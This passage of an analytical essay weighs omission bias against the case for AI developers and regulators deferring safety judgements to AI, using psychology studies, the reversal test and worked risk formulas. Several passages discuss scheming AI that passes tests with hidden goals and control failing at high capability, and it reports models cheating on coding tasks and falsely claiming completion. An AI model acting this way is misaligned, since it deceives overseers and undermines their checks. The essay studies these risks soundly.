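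Häggström thinks some risks of extinction are small enough to ignore, such as a probability of 10⁻³⁰. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks should count for a great deal, although he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested the name "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. He thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give a figure, but says his limit is far below the present risk, which he estimates as a double-digit percentage. He argues that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system, but doubts that their current tests can show this, partly because a capable AI could deceive the testers.

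People have taken such a risk at least once before. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely. The test went ahead, and their report, dated 1946, still recommended further work.

Häggström warns against applying a limit such as Aaronson's to one release at a time. If every new model from every company carried a 2% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Similarly, a company that defers to each new model at a risk it finds acceptable may end up taking a very large risk overall. So may a company that puts off deferring month after month. If each month of waiting carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, waiting ten months carries a risk of nearly 10%. A fair comparison of deferring and waiting has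 to cover the same period for both, or the one judged month by month will look safer than it is.

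## Whether developers and governments may rely on the distinction

A bystander who fails to rescue a stranger can sometimes plead that they only allowed the harm. That plea sounds much weaker from a lifeguard, whose job is to prevent drownings. The distinction still limits what a lifeguard may do, since nobody thinks he may drown one swimmer to save two others. Regulators and the safety boards of AI companies also have a duty to prevent harm, so they can't simply use the bystander's excuse. Psychologists have studied how observers judge people with such duties and how those people make decisions, and the two sets of findings support different conclusions.

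### How observers judge people with responsibility

Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, ran three experiments with stories in which one person harms another, either by an act such as lying or by an omission such as deliberately withholding the truth. They varied whether the two were friends or strangers, and whether one had authority over the other. Subjects judged the acts more harshly than the omissions, but the gap was smaller when the person causing the harm had more responsibility for the victim. In those cases, subjects seemed to look at the outcome more than at whether anyone had broken a prohibition.

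In one scenario from *Do no harm* (Baron, 1996), someone selling a car doesn't mention a possible fault. Subjects thought this silence was worse if the buyer was a friend than if the buyer was a stranger, but they condemned lying about the fault almost equally in both cases. Responsibility made the omission look worse and hardly affected judgments of the act, so subjects judged the two more similarly. The public might judge a regulator in the same way, although the car seller means to deceive the buyer and a regulator that forbids deference to AI means to protect people.

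The share of people who show omission bias varies widely from story to story. Baron reports a share above 90% for a story in which failing to shoot one prisoner leads to the deaths of three others. In some unpublished data, the share was zero for a story in which a person failed to prevent a crime they had planned with somebody else. An AI company whose own system is becoming dangerous is a little like that person, because it helped set up the harm it could now prevent, but unlike that person, it never wanted the harm.

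Baron is a utilitarian and thinks acts and omissions differ morally only when their consequences do. He still finds the distinction useful, because societies work better when particular people are responsible for particular decisions. My doctor has to read my blood test before filing it, but another doctor who happens to see it on the desk doesn't have to warn me about it. If people constantly intervened in each other's decisions, this division of labour would weaken, so leaving a problem to the person responsible can be the right choice even when it does some harm. The person responsible has no such reason to leave it alone. On Baron's view, an agency tasked with preventing AI catastrophes can't excuse itself by saying that it merely failed to prevent one. A company could more plausibly say that policing its rivals' systems isn't its job, at least if someone else is doing it.

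People in charge may not escape blame by letting someone else decide. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, gave 209 people a story about a manager and a technician discussing a cheap spare part that increases pollution. Neither cares about the environment. In some versions the manager decides to install the part, and in others the technician does. Readers blamed the manager more than the technician in both, and they did not blame the manager less when the manager left the decision to the technician.

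This seems to conflict with the visual puzzle experiment, in which people treated those who had delegated to an algorithm more leniently after a failure. But the participants in that experiment were equals, and none held an office. A board that let an AI make its safety judgements would probably be more like the manager, since the public would expect the board to answer for safety whoever made the decision.

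### How accountability affects decisions

Imagining being responsible for others can reduce the reluctance to act. Researchers asked 2,399 people recruited online to picture themselves as a patient, a parent deciding for a child, a doctor treating one patient, or a medical director writing guidelines. Each then decided whether to choose a vaccine against a deadly flu. Getting the vaccine was less risky than going without it, but 48% chose it as patients, compared with 57% as parents, 63% as medical directors and 73% as doctors. The safety official of an AI company might likewise find it easier than a member of the public to compare the total harm from acting with the total harm from not acting.

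But people who imagine being a doctor don't have to explain a patient's death to anyone. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked subjects whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They varied its risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether subjects felt accountable for their decision. Subjects were especially unwilling to accept risk when the drug was not yet on sale and when they felt accountable. Accountable subjects were also more likely to put off deciding on a new drug of moderate or high risk, or to pass the decision to someone else, although the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

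Tetlock and Boettger suggest that two motives reinforce each other. People feel losses more strongly than gains, and they want to avoid blame for a change that imposes losses on an identifiable group. The accountable subjects also reasoned about the problem in more complex ways, so careful thought about a drug, or about an AI, can go together with a refusal that lets people die. Tetlock and Boettger are cautious about calling this a bias, because a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework can look reasonable in another. An official who approves a drug and then faces the families of its victims may lose the authority to approve later drugs.

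The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) describe a similar pattern in a real regulator. They argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may be sold, puts "inordinate emphasis" on errors of commission compared with errors of omission, and they think its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. They also criticise the agency's strong aversion to ambiguous risks (those whose size is itself uncertain), which they call the opposite of what is desirable.

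Aversion to ambiguity can be a mistake when a decision is reversible. If one drug is certain to kill 1 in 1,000 patients and another is equally likely to kill 2 in 1,000 or nobody, both carry the same expected risk. The second is still the better one to approve, because the regulator can watch what happens, then withdraw the drug if it proves deadly or keep it for decades if it proves harmless. A company could learn in the same way from partial deference to an AI on tasks that it can take back. Full deference to a scheming AI might leave nobody able to reverse the decision, so aversion to ambiguity may be sensible there.

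Expertise does not remove the preference for doing nothing either. *Omission bias and decision making in pulmonary and critical care medicine* (2005) describes a survey of three cases sent to 500 lung specialists, 125 of whom replied. Each case had two versions, and an earlier account of the survey, *Omission Bias Influences the Medical Decisions of Pulmonary Specialists* (Aberegg and Terry, 2004), explains how they differed. In the first case, a patient was unlikely to have a blood clot in the lung. If another doctor had already ordered tests, so that stopping them took an action, 71% of the specialists let the tests go ahead. If nobody had ordered any, 53% chose to test.

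The second case concerned treatment for septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Half of the specialists chose the worse treatment when they could do so by leaving things as they were, compared with 29% when they could not. In the third case, about tube feeding, the two versions produced similar results (54% and 50%). Three quarters of the specialists did not reply, and the result in the first case was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), so the survey is better evidence that experts can have the bias than of how strong it is. The first case is the most relevant here because doing nothing meant more medicine, and the doctors let a process continue because it was already under way.

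These findings suggest how a board or regulator might behave if it had to justify deferring to an AI. If it were approving deference for the first time, it would tend to demand a lower risk than it tolerates from human safety work, commission another review or refer the question to someone else. If the AI were already making the judgements, the board or regulator would probably accept the same risk more readily, as Tetlock and Boettger's subjects did with drugs already on sale. Waiting for another review would feel prudent in either case, even if the danger grew in the meantime.

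The direction also depends on who asks for the justification. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that accountability nearly always changes decisions but does not always improve them. Sometimes people defend what they already believe more stridently, or conform to the views of the audience they answer to. A regulator answering to voters who fear AI would then lean towards refusal, and a company board answering to investors who want faster research would lean towards deference, whatever the actual risks.

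Observers could correct some of this, since they condemn omissions by people in positions of responsibility. But they have to know what harm an omission allowed. Nobody can say which patients an unapproved drug would have saved, even though the victims of an approved drug can be identified. Jurors who knew that an AI had found a cancer blamed radiologists more for missing it, so a regulator that published what a rejected AI had advised would make its own omissions easier to judge.

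### Why a government can't simply plead that it did nothing

Some legal scholars argue that governments have no right to the plea in the first place. Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, discuss studies that seemed to show that executions deter murder. If each execution prevents several murders, they argue, a state that refuses to execute anyone chooses a policy under which more innocent people die. Opponents reply that the state kills the person it executes but merely fails to prevent the murders. Sunstein and Vermeule answer that this contrast is misleading because government is "a special kind of moral agent". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

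1. A government always has some policy towards what private people do. Permitting a practice is a policy, and so is forbidding it while doing little to stop it.
2. A government is therefore responsible for the results of what it permits, and can't describe itself as a bystander who happened not to act.
3. A government has a duty to protect people from being killed by others.
4. When two policies differ in how many people die, it should therefore choose the one with fewer deaths, unless something else of moral importance separates them.

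Although governments always choose, the first two premises don't show that everything they permit is something they do. A private person who watches a child drown has also made a choice and is responsible for it, yet has only allowed the drowning. The third premise provides most of the argument's support, because a duty to protect gives a government much stronger reasons to prevent harm than a stranger has.

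Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepts that governments have special duties but denies that these make failing to deter a murder morally equivalent to carrying out an execution. The state kills deliberately when it executes someone, but it does not intend the murders it fails to prevent. She also considers the deterrence studies highly suspect. Another reply, *Killing in Good Conscience*, objects that the argument for executions would also justify other injustices by the state. A government that accepted the argument without limits could, for example, seize a company's AI or imprison its researchers whenever its estimates of the risk favoured doing so.

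Many people think it is worse to intend a harm than to foresee it as a side effect. The philosopher David Enoch argues that even if this distinction matters for individuals, there is strong reason to deny that it matters in itself for a state. If he is right, Steiker loses one of her main grounds for treating executions differently.

A regulator deciding on deference doesn't need to settle that disagreement. Suppose that forbidding deference leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe and permitting it leaves an 8% chance. The regulator doesn't want a catastrophe under either policy, and in both cases the harm would come from a private company's system. Steiker's objection to executions therefore gives the regulator no reason to prefer the ban. If the regulator gave double weight to a catastrophe under permission, it would compare 16 with 10 and forbid deference, accepting two extra percentage points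 of risk to avoid having approved the policy that led to a catastrophe.

The distinction has more force when the government does more than give permission. If a ministry put an AI in charge of the ministry's decisions about which systems are safe, or ordered reluctant companies to defer to the AI, the government would be much more closely connected to any harm the AI did. A ban can also count as doing harm if it takes away protection the public already has a claim to. The government's reasons for giving more weight to harm it does than to harm it allows can therefore favour either side, and they are weakest when it is only choosing between a general permission and a general prohibition.

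### Why developers have even less of an excuse

Unlike a developer, a government can at least say that it did not build the dangerous systems. If a company refuses to defer to AI on safety and its own successor system causes a catastrophe, the company has let itself do harm, which is worse than failing to stop a stranger from doing harm.

Some people who have worked for these companies nonetheless think that acting needs more justification than not acting. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI, says developers should not impose significant risks on other people without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He says benefits 1.1 times the harms would not be enough, but benefits ten times the harms might be, if the developer were confident that its estimates weren't wrong by a factor of ten. He fears the consequences of acting more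 than those of not acting, and thinks this is appropriate when a failure can't be undone.

Saunders's margin resembles a very high act–omission weight, but he defends it on the grounds that people misjudge risks, especially when they have money, power or years of work invested in a project, rather than on the grounds that doing harm is worse than allowing it. This is an equally good reason to distrust a company's claim that its AI is trustworthy and its claim that its next system will be safe under human judgement. An extinction caused by a rival would also be irreversible, so irreversibility alone doesn't favour inaction. Saunders's argument is stronger when he applies his rule to building dangerous systems at all, because a company that neither builds nor defers adds no danger of its own.

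The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses that wider question in a post from November 2025, when he was leaving the funding organisation Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. He estimates at least a ten per cent chance that the kind of technology Anthropic is building will destroy humanity's future, and he doesn't think the technology's benefits currently justify that risk. He also thinks no private company, including Anthropic, should have the power to endanger everyone alive in this way.

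Carlsmith's worries include deferring to AI. He thinks no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and describes the best available plan as getting lucky or getting "the AIs to solve the problem for us". Those AIs might be faulty or working against the people relying on them, and they would have to make rapid progress in a field where nobody can safely learn from the worst failures. He thinks the plan might succeed, but that humanity should be trying extremely hard not to bet everyone's lives on it.

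Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway. That possibility could affect whether going ahead is the less dangerous course, but it would not mean that a company merely allowed a catastrophe its own system caused. He thinks the real solution is for companies and governments to restrain development together until people understand much better how to do it safely. He supports this even though it brings its own dangers, such as extreme concentrations of power.

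Carlsmith nevertheless thinks it can be right to work at Anthropic. He believes, without much confidence, that the company does more good than harm, because it can do safety research, set an example to the industry and support regulation in ways that outsiders cannot. He adds that this isn't decisive, since someone could do good work inside a company that was harmful overall. An employee can therefore ask what difference their own work makes, but the company also has to ask whether it may impose the risk at all. Carlsmith accepts that his salary and shares could distort his judgement, and that people may read his move as a stronger endorsement of Anthropic than he intends.

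Participants in an online debate about Anthropic disagreed over whether a company may race to build dangerous AI to make the outcome safer. One argued that building a doomsday machine breaks a simple moral rule, even if others are breaking it too. By analogy, if several gangs are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to work. The participant also argued that a company should not treat the arrival of dangerous AI as inevitable, because a general who is certain that war is coming will never accept responsibility for starting one.

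The other participant thought the rule fails when disaster is likely whatever one does. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons while others kept theirs might leave everyone less safe. This participant agreed that pushing ahead would be highly reckless if only one company could cause human extinction and that company could simply stop. But Anthropic can't bring the risk to zero by stopping, the participant argued, so it should take whichever course reduces the risk most. On this view, the distinction between acts and omissions doesn't apply when a terrible outcome is plausible even if the company does nothing.

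That last claim goes too far, since killing someone who was already in danger is still killing. The murder comparison also has a weakness, because Bob gains nothing from a slightly clumsier murderer's intentions, whereas a careful developer hopes to lower the risk that everyone already faces. The two participants disagree about consent, as people generally do in disputes about shared risk. They also disagree about what would happen if a company shut down a multibillion-dollar business for fear of extinction. The first expects this would shock governments and other developers into taking the danger seriously, while the second expects the others to carry on.

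The rule against building a doomsday machine applies to building the machine, not to deferring to AI. A company that keeps building more powerful systems has already broken the rule, and keeping safety judgements with humans doesn't bring it back into compliance. The company needs some other reason to think that human judgement makes the systems safer than deferring to AI would.

Anyone who announces or rejects a pause in training should therefore count the harms of delay as well as those of proceeding. In its 2026 account of automating its research, OpenAI acknowledges both the safety benefits that waiting would postpone and the danger of going ahead. To weigh these harms as well as acknowledge them, a company would have to estimate what its rivals might do during a pause, what its researchers could learn in that time, and what its own next system might do without a pause. Saunders proposes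 that developers examine costs and benefits with equal rigour, submit the comparison to independent reviewers, and write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop racing. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and perhaps publish its alignment research for others to use, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

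## How to tell a justified refusal to defer from a biased one

A safety committee may be right to refuse to defer to an AI even if it gives no extra weight to harm from its own acts (an act–omission weight k of 1), because deferring may be more dangerous than refusing. Several good reasons for refusing are reasons to think deferring is more dangerous, so they belong in the estimate of how likely deferring is to end in catastrophe. A committee that raises its estimate for these reasons and then demands an extra margin of safety because of them is counting them twice.

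### Reasons that hold even if k is 1

Deferring may be impossible to undo, while a company that waits can still defer next year. Waiting is most valuable if the company will learn something in the meantime. Take the invented example again, in which the AI has a 20% chance of being untrustworthy and deferring leads to catastrophe 30% of the time if it is and 5% if it isn't. Suppose that more research would show for certain which kind of AI it is. The developer would then defer only to a trustworthy one, and the total risk would be

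0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

The research would be worth waiting for unless the delay itself added more than four percentage points of risk. If the research exposed only half of the untrustworthy AIs and never raised a false alarm, the risk would be

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.08,

and it would be worth accepting at most two points of extra risk to get it. A developer that expects to learn nothing can't justify waiting in this way.

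But waiting can close options too. Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks developers should defer to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, and probably no more capable than the best human experts, because weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. A company that keeps scaling while it waits may lose the chance to defer to such an AI and may later have to decide whether to trust one that is more likely to be scheming. Waiting also uses up the company's lead over its rivals. Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that AIs would manage the risks at over 90%, given a good start and a lead of perhaps a month, but he expects developers to be unsure how much time the AIs will need. This argument is weaker against a company that stops scaling while it waits, especially if its rivals stop too.

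Hidden goals that tests miss are another reason to refuse to defer. Suppose that every trustworthy AI passes a company's tests, but so do 90% of untrustworthy ones. If the company thought it 20% likely that its AI was untrustworthy, a pass would lower that figure only to 0.18 ÷ 0.98, or about 18%. The strongest reply is that people would use the same tests to approve the company's next system, and the tests would miss hidden goals there too. Control offers some protection in both cases, but Greenblatt expects it to become infeasible once systems are capable enough. Weak tests are therefore a poor reason to refuse to defer while still building the next system, though they are a good reason not to build it.

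The errors of AI researchers may also be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Suppose ten studies all find that a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AIs behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading could be 10%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI agents are especially likely to share errors because they share training data and even internal parameters. In addition, training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice.

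Some of the mistakes may not look human. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the system being tested. The paper also cites developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many errors of this kind, but the paper predicts that this will get harder as the tasks become harder to check.

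However, human researchers share assumptions and blind spots too. The paper itself gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Experiments eventually corrected them, but an alignment researcher may discover a mistake only when a misaligned system is already in use. A company still faces this danger if AIs produce thousands of results and a few people make the final judgement, because those people have to combine the same correlated evidence.

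The people who decide may also profit from deferring, since an AI that takes over research could make their company faster and more valuable. Greenblatt writes that avoiding deference becomes increasingly uncompetitive as AI systems improve. Outsiders therefore have a reason to distrust a company's estimate of the risk of deferring. They should be just as wary of its estimate of the risk of building its next system under human judgement, since that system would also bring profits. Some of the company's researchers may prefer not to defer because they want to keep making judgements that an AI would take over. No study appears to have measured how much such interests affect decisions about deferring, but they are a good reason to ask independent people to estimate both risks.

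All of these reasons affect the estimated risks, so a committee that relies on them should be able to say what evidence would change its mind. If it gets that evidence and still refuses, it is refusing for some other reason.

### Swapping the default

A committee can look for omission bias by imagining that the AI already makes the company's safety judgements, with the same risks and the same evidence about its trustworthiness, and asking whether it would take those judgements back. If the committee would leave the AI in charge in that case but refuses to put it in charge now, it is choosing whichever arrangement requires no action.

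The comparison is fair only if the two situations don't differ in other ways, such as the AI's track record or how hard it would be to take work back from it. To remove such differences, the members can imagine setting up a new company where nobody makes safety judgements yet and both arrangements are equally easy to introduce.

A committee could also avoid refusing by default if it recorded each refusal as a decision to keep safety judgements with people until a certain date, together with the estimated risk of doing so. *The making of Homo Honoratus* (2024) describes a field experiment on debt repayment that tested a similar idea. One message implied that people had failed to respond inadvertently, and another treated their silence as a deliberate choice. The repayment rate was 12% with the first message and 23.2% with the second, across nearly 40,000 responses. However, debtors know that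 they are supposed to pay, and the second message may have worked partly by embarrassing or alarming them. The experiment shows that people behave differently when they can't treat silence as neutral, but not that they judge risks better.

In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that people who write reports for boards should randomise the order of the options for each member. A company could vary the default in the same way, telling half of the members that human judgement is the current arrangement and the other half that deference is. If each half voted to keep the arrangement it was told was current, the board would know that its vote reflected the wording. Davies and Roy-Stang propose many such remedies and studies for AI safety but did not test them.

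Changing the real default uses omission bias instead of correcting it. *Nudging Immunity* proposes vaccinating children in schools and day care by default, so that children whose parents do nothing are vaccinated. Vaccination's long safety record justifies this, but no AI has a comparable record in safety work. *Nudging Immunity* also points out that the tendencies psychologists call omission bias are "not necessarily irrational" and might survive careful reflection. A committee member who sees the inconsistency and still wants to avoid acting may be expressing a moral view, such as the doctrine of doing and allowing. But that view is about who does harm, so the member would have to explain why leaving their own AI in charge is not a way of doing harm.

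### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) gives a more general way to detect attachment to the status quo. Bostrom and Ord developed it for debates about raising human intelligence, for example by genetic engineering. Opponents fear that cleverer people would be more easily bored or would invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be better if people were slightly less intelligent. Almost nobody thinks so. The opponents must then believe that the present level is better than any level just above or below it, which would be a remarkable coincidence, since few levels can have this property.

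The test has four steps:

1. Take a quantity that a proposal would increase, and suppose you think the increase would be bad overall.
2. Ask whether a decrease in the same quantity would also be bad overall.
3. If so, explain why the present amount is better than slightly more and slightly less.
4. If you can't explain this, suspect status quo bias.

Part of their evidence for this bias comes from a survey of electricity customers in California. Some customers had much more reliable service than others, and both groups chose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred the combination they already had, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service of the other group. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. Customers may have adapted to their service,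 for example by buying a generator, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

A committee can apply the test to the share of its company's safety judgements that AIs make. If it doesn't want to increase the share, it should ask whether it wants to reduce it. If it does, it passes the test, because it thinks AIs already make too many of these judgements. If it wants neither, it has to explain why the present share is right, which is difficult if the share keeps rising. A committee that thought 20% was right last year and thinks 40% is right this year, with no new evidence about the AIs, is approving whatever the current share is.

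Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes justify keeping a quantity at its present level. The difficulty of changing it may outweigh the benefit, which is why it is unclear whether the United States should adopt the metric system. Natural selection may also have brought the quantity close to its best value, as it probably did with the size of the heart relative to the body. A company that had tried different divisions of work between people and AIs, and had measured the errors under each, could make a similar argument for its present one.

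A committee's best defence is that giving AIs slightly more authority might take the company past the point where people can still correct them, while giving them slightly less would not. For Bostrom and Ord, an argument from risk succeeds only if the expected losses from a change exceed its expected gains, and removing a danger counts as a gain. The committee would therefore have to count the catastrophes that a trustworthy AI might prevent as well as those that an untrustworthy one might cause, so its defence depends on its estimates of both.

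The reversal test is also less informative about large changes. Bostrom and Ord note that a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a value better than its neighbours. A committee could reasonably refuse full deference because it believes the best arrangement lies somewhere between no deference and full deference. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to justify the status quo, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

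### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a second test that accounts for the drawbacks and risks of changing. In their example, a poison gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will slightly damage everyone's brain, but a safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Most people would want the therapy. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, and everyone will then become cleverer than they were before it arrived. Adding new poison to the water to prevent this seems absurd. If it is good to let intelligence rise in this way, it would probably have been good to use the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

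The story works because it separates two meanings of "the status quo", keeping things the same and doing nothing. The therapy keeps intelligence at its present level, which appeals to people who want things to stay the same. When the poison disappears, they can keep intelligence at that level only by taking a harmful action, and most would rather do nothing. Bostrom and Ord use this conflict to show how much of the original objection came from attachment to the status quo.

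A similar story about AI might begin with an illness that keeps half of a company's safety researchers at home for a year. The company can either accept worse safety work or let an AI make some of the judgements these researchers used to make. Suppose it chooses the AI. When the researchers recover, the company can keep the AI alongside them or remove it and return to the original arrangement. If the company would keep the AI, it has a reason to add it now, while everyone is healthy.

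The committee could give other answers without contradicting itself. It may prefer a year of worse safety work to relying on an AI that might be scheming. Or it may think that an AI is better than no one but worse than a researcher, and want to remove it when the researchers return because people who have an AI's answer stop looking for their own. Either answer reflects a view about the AI's quality, not merely a preference for the present arrangement.

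The AI story is also a weaker argument than the original. During the year, the company would learn something about the AI, so the committee might keep it because of its record. That would give no reason to adopt the AI without a record, so the story must assume that the company learned nothing. Even then, the story supports only adding an AI to human judgement. Under full deference, the AI would replace that judgement, and the researchers' opinions would no longer be needed when they returned.

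Both tests concern only how good or bad the consequences would be. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether there are moral constraints on action, and they accept that the difference between acting and allowing could distinguish their two stories about intelligence. So someone who refuses to defer because the company would be doing harm can fail both tests without being biased, but this defence isn't available to someone who refuses because deferring would be more dangerous.

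### Judging from the position of the people at risk

People can sometimes judge a choice better if it is not their own, so a committee member could ask what they would advise another company to do with the same AI and the same risks. But most of the observers who judged the tennis player in the salad dressing story still showed the bias, so taking an observer's position is not enough. It may help more to take the position of somebody who could die. Ritov and Baron give the example of a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, all picked at random from the same population. Before anyone knows who will be picked, each person is twice as likely to die if the decision maker does nothing, so each would prefer the decision maker to act. The decision maker may expect to feel worse after killing the five, but Ritov and Baron think it would be selfish to let that regret decide the matter.

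Baron (1992), in *The effect of normative beliefs on anticipated emotions*, tested whether this kind of argument changes people's answers. He asked 120 people, most of them students, about two cases. In one, a flu killed 10 in 10,000 young children and a vaccine against it killed 5 in 10,000. In the other, captors were going to murder two prisoners unless the participant killed a third. Sixty-three participants then read an argument that they should consider the choice from the point of view of the people affected, who cared only about their chance of survival. They answered the questions again, as did 38 others who had only been asked to think again.

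| | Before the argument | After the argument | Thought again without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should vaccinate | 51 of 63 | 59 of 63 | from 31 to 32 of 38 |
| Should kill one prisoner to save two | 14 of 63 | 36 of 63 | 8 of 38 both times |
| Would kill one prisoner to save two | 9 of 63 | 17 of 63 | 2 both times |

The argument changed many people's answers, while thinking again made almost no difference. In the vaccine case, the argument also changed what people said they would do and whether they expected to feel guiltier after vaccinating. In the prisoner case, many accepted that they should kill but did not believe they would. One wrote, "I agree with the argument but could not do it." Deferring to an AI is more like the vaccine case, since the same people face the risk from either choice and nobody has to pull a trigger.

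The experiment is the most direct evidence that an exercise of this kind reduces omission bias, but it has limits. Participants answered again right after reading the argument, so some may have given the answer it recommended, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Baron also admits that it is controversial to treat killing the prisoner as the right answer. Someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing would say that participants who changed their answer gave up a sound moral view. The people at risk may also care about more than their chances of being harmed. Research on betrayal aversion suggests that some would rather face a danger from a stranger than a slightly smaller one from a company that had promised to protect them.

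### The weight that a refusal implies

A committee can also calculate how much extra weight its refusal gives to doing harm, much as psychologists derived k from the vaccine risks that parents would accept. The following rule and its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the literature. Let p_D be the chance of catastrophe if the company defers, and p_W the chance if it withholds deference. Let s be the share of p_W that comes from harm the company does itself, for example through its own next system. The two catastrophes are equally bad, and harm the company does counts k times as much as harm it allows.

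Suppose, to be cautious about deferring, that the company would be doing all of the harm in p_D. The weighted risk of deferring is then

k × p_D.

If the company withholds deference, it does a share s of the harm and allows the rest, so the weighted risk is

k × s × p_W + (1 − s) × p_W = p_W × (1 + s(k − 1)).

The company should defer if the weighted risk of deferring is lower:

k × p_D < p_W × (1 + s(k − 1)).

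Dividing both sides by k × p_W gives the rule:

p_D ÷ p_W < (1 + s(k − 1)) ÷ k.

Suppose that deferring carries a 6% risk and withholding carries a 10% risk, so that p_D ÷ p_W is 0.6, and that k is 2. If the company would stop building and all the danger would come from rivals, s is 0 and the threshold is 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5. Since 0.6 is above the threshold, the company should withhold deference, even though deferring is less likely to end in catastrophe. If the company would continue building and half of the danger would come from its own systems, s is 0.5 and the threshold is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, so the company should defer. The two cases differ only in who would do the harm if the company refused.

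The threshold for other values is as follows. The company should defer if p_D ÷ p_W is below the figure in the table.

| Weight on doing harm | s = 0 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| k = 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| k = 10 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 1 |

The threshold never falls below s, however large k becomes. If p_D ÷ p_W is lower than s, the company would do more harm by refusing to defer than by deferring, so even someone who cared only about the harm they did would defer.

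To find the weight that a refusal implies, solve the rule for k. A company that refuses must have a k of at least

(1 − s) × p_W ÷ (p_D − s × p_W).

With risks of 6% and 10%, a company that would stop building needs a k of at least 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, to justify refusing. If half of the 10% risk would come from its own systems, it needs a k of at least 5 ÷ 1, or 5. If 60% or more would come from its own systems, no k is large enough. A weight of 1.7 is easy to defend for someone who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing. If a committee thinks doing harm is only somewhat worse than allowing it, but its refusal implies a weight of 5, it has either left out one of its reasons or is giving harm from acting more weight than it believes is right. It can check by applying the same weight to its other decisions. For example, a committee with a k of 5 should also demand a large margin of safety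 before it approves the next training run.

The rule weights the risk of deferring too heavily, because some of the 6% is danger that would exist anyway and that the AI would only fail to stop. Suppose the company stops building, k is 2, and the company would do the harm in four of the six points and allow it in the other two. The weighted risk of deferring is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, the same as the risk of withholding, so the company has no reason to prefer either. People who think the constraint on doing harm is weaker when everyone faces both risks can use a k closer to 1.

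Writing the two risks next to each other may help. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, researchers asked 126 people to rate programmes for treating an invented cancer. One programme in each pair saved more patients but left them with an unpleasant symptom, such as chest pain. People who saw both programmes on one page rated the one that saved more lives as more ethical, while those who saw them one at a time rated the two about equally. To test whether seeing both together would reduce omission bias, the researchers told some participants that the treatment had caused the symptom and others that the treatment had failed to remove it. This made no difference to the ratings in either arrangement, so the study found no omission bias that the comparison could have reduced, and the question remains open. The researchers also excluded about half of the people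 they recruited because they had failed a comprehension check.

There is even less evidence about the other exercises. No published experiment appears to have tested whether the reversal tests or an estimate of k would change a decision about deferring to an AI. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, language models became more biased when they imagined the reverse situation after giving an answer. The same might happen to people, so a committee should compare the two situations before any member states a view.

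### What the tests leave open

A committee cannot learn from any of these exercises how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose its members agree only that deferring carries a risk of between 3% and 15%, and withholding a risk of between 5% and 20%. The ratio p_D ÷ p_W could then be anything from 0.15 to 3, a range that includes nearly every threshold in the table. If none of the danger would come from the company's own systems, changing k from 1.5 to 2 only moves the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5, which matters much less than the uncertainty in the ratio. The committee would learn more from better evidence about the AI and the company's next system than from a more precise moral weight.

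A committee that refuses to defer to an AI out of omission bias may still be making the right decision, because the AI might have caused a catastrophe. Showing that the committee reasoned badly doesn't show that the AI is trustworthy. A reversal test can also make an unbiased refusal look biased. Bostrom and Ord infer that people whose judgement changes after the test were biased before it, but people also change their minds because an argument is clever or because they can't immediately answer it.

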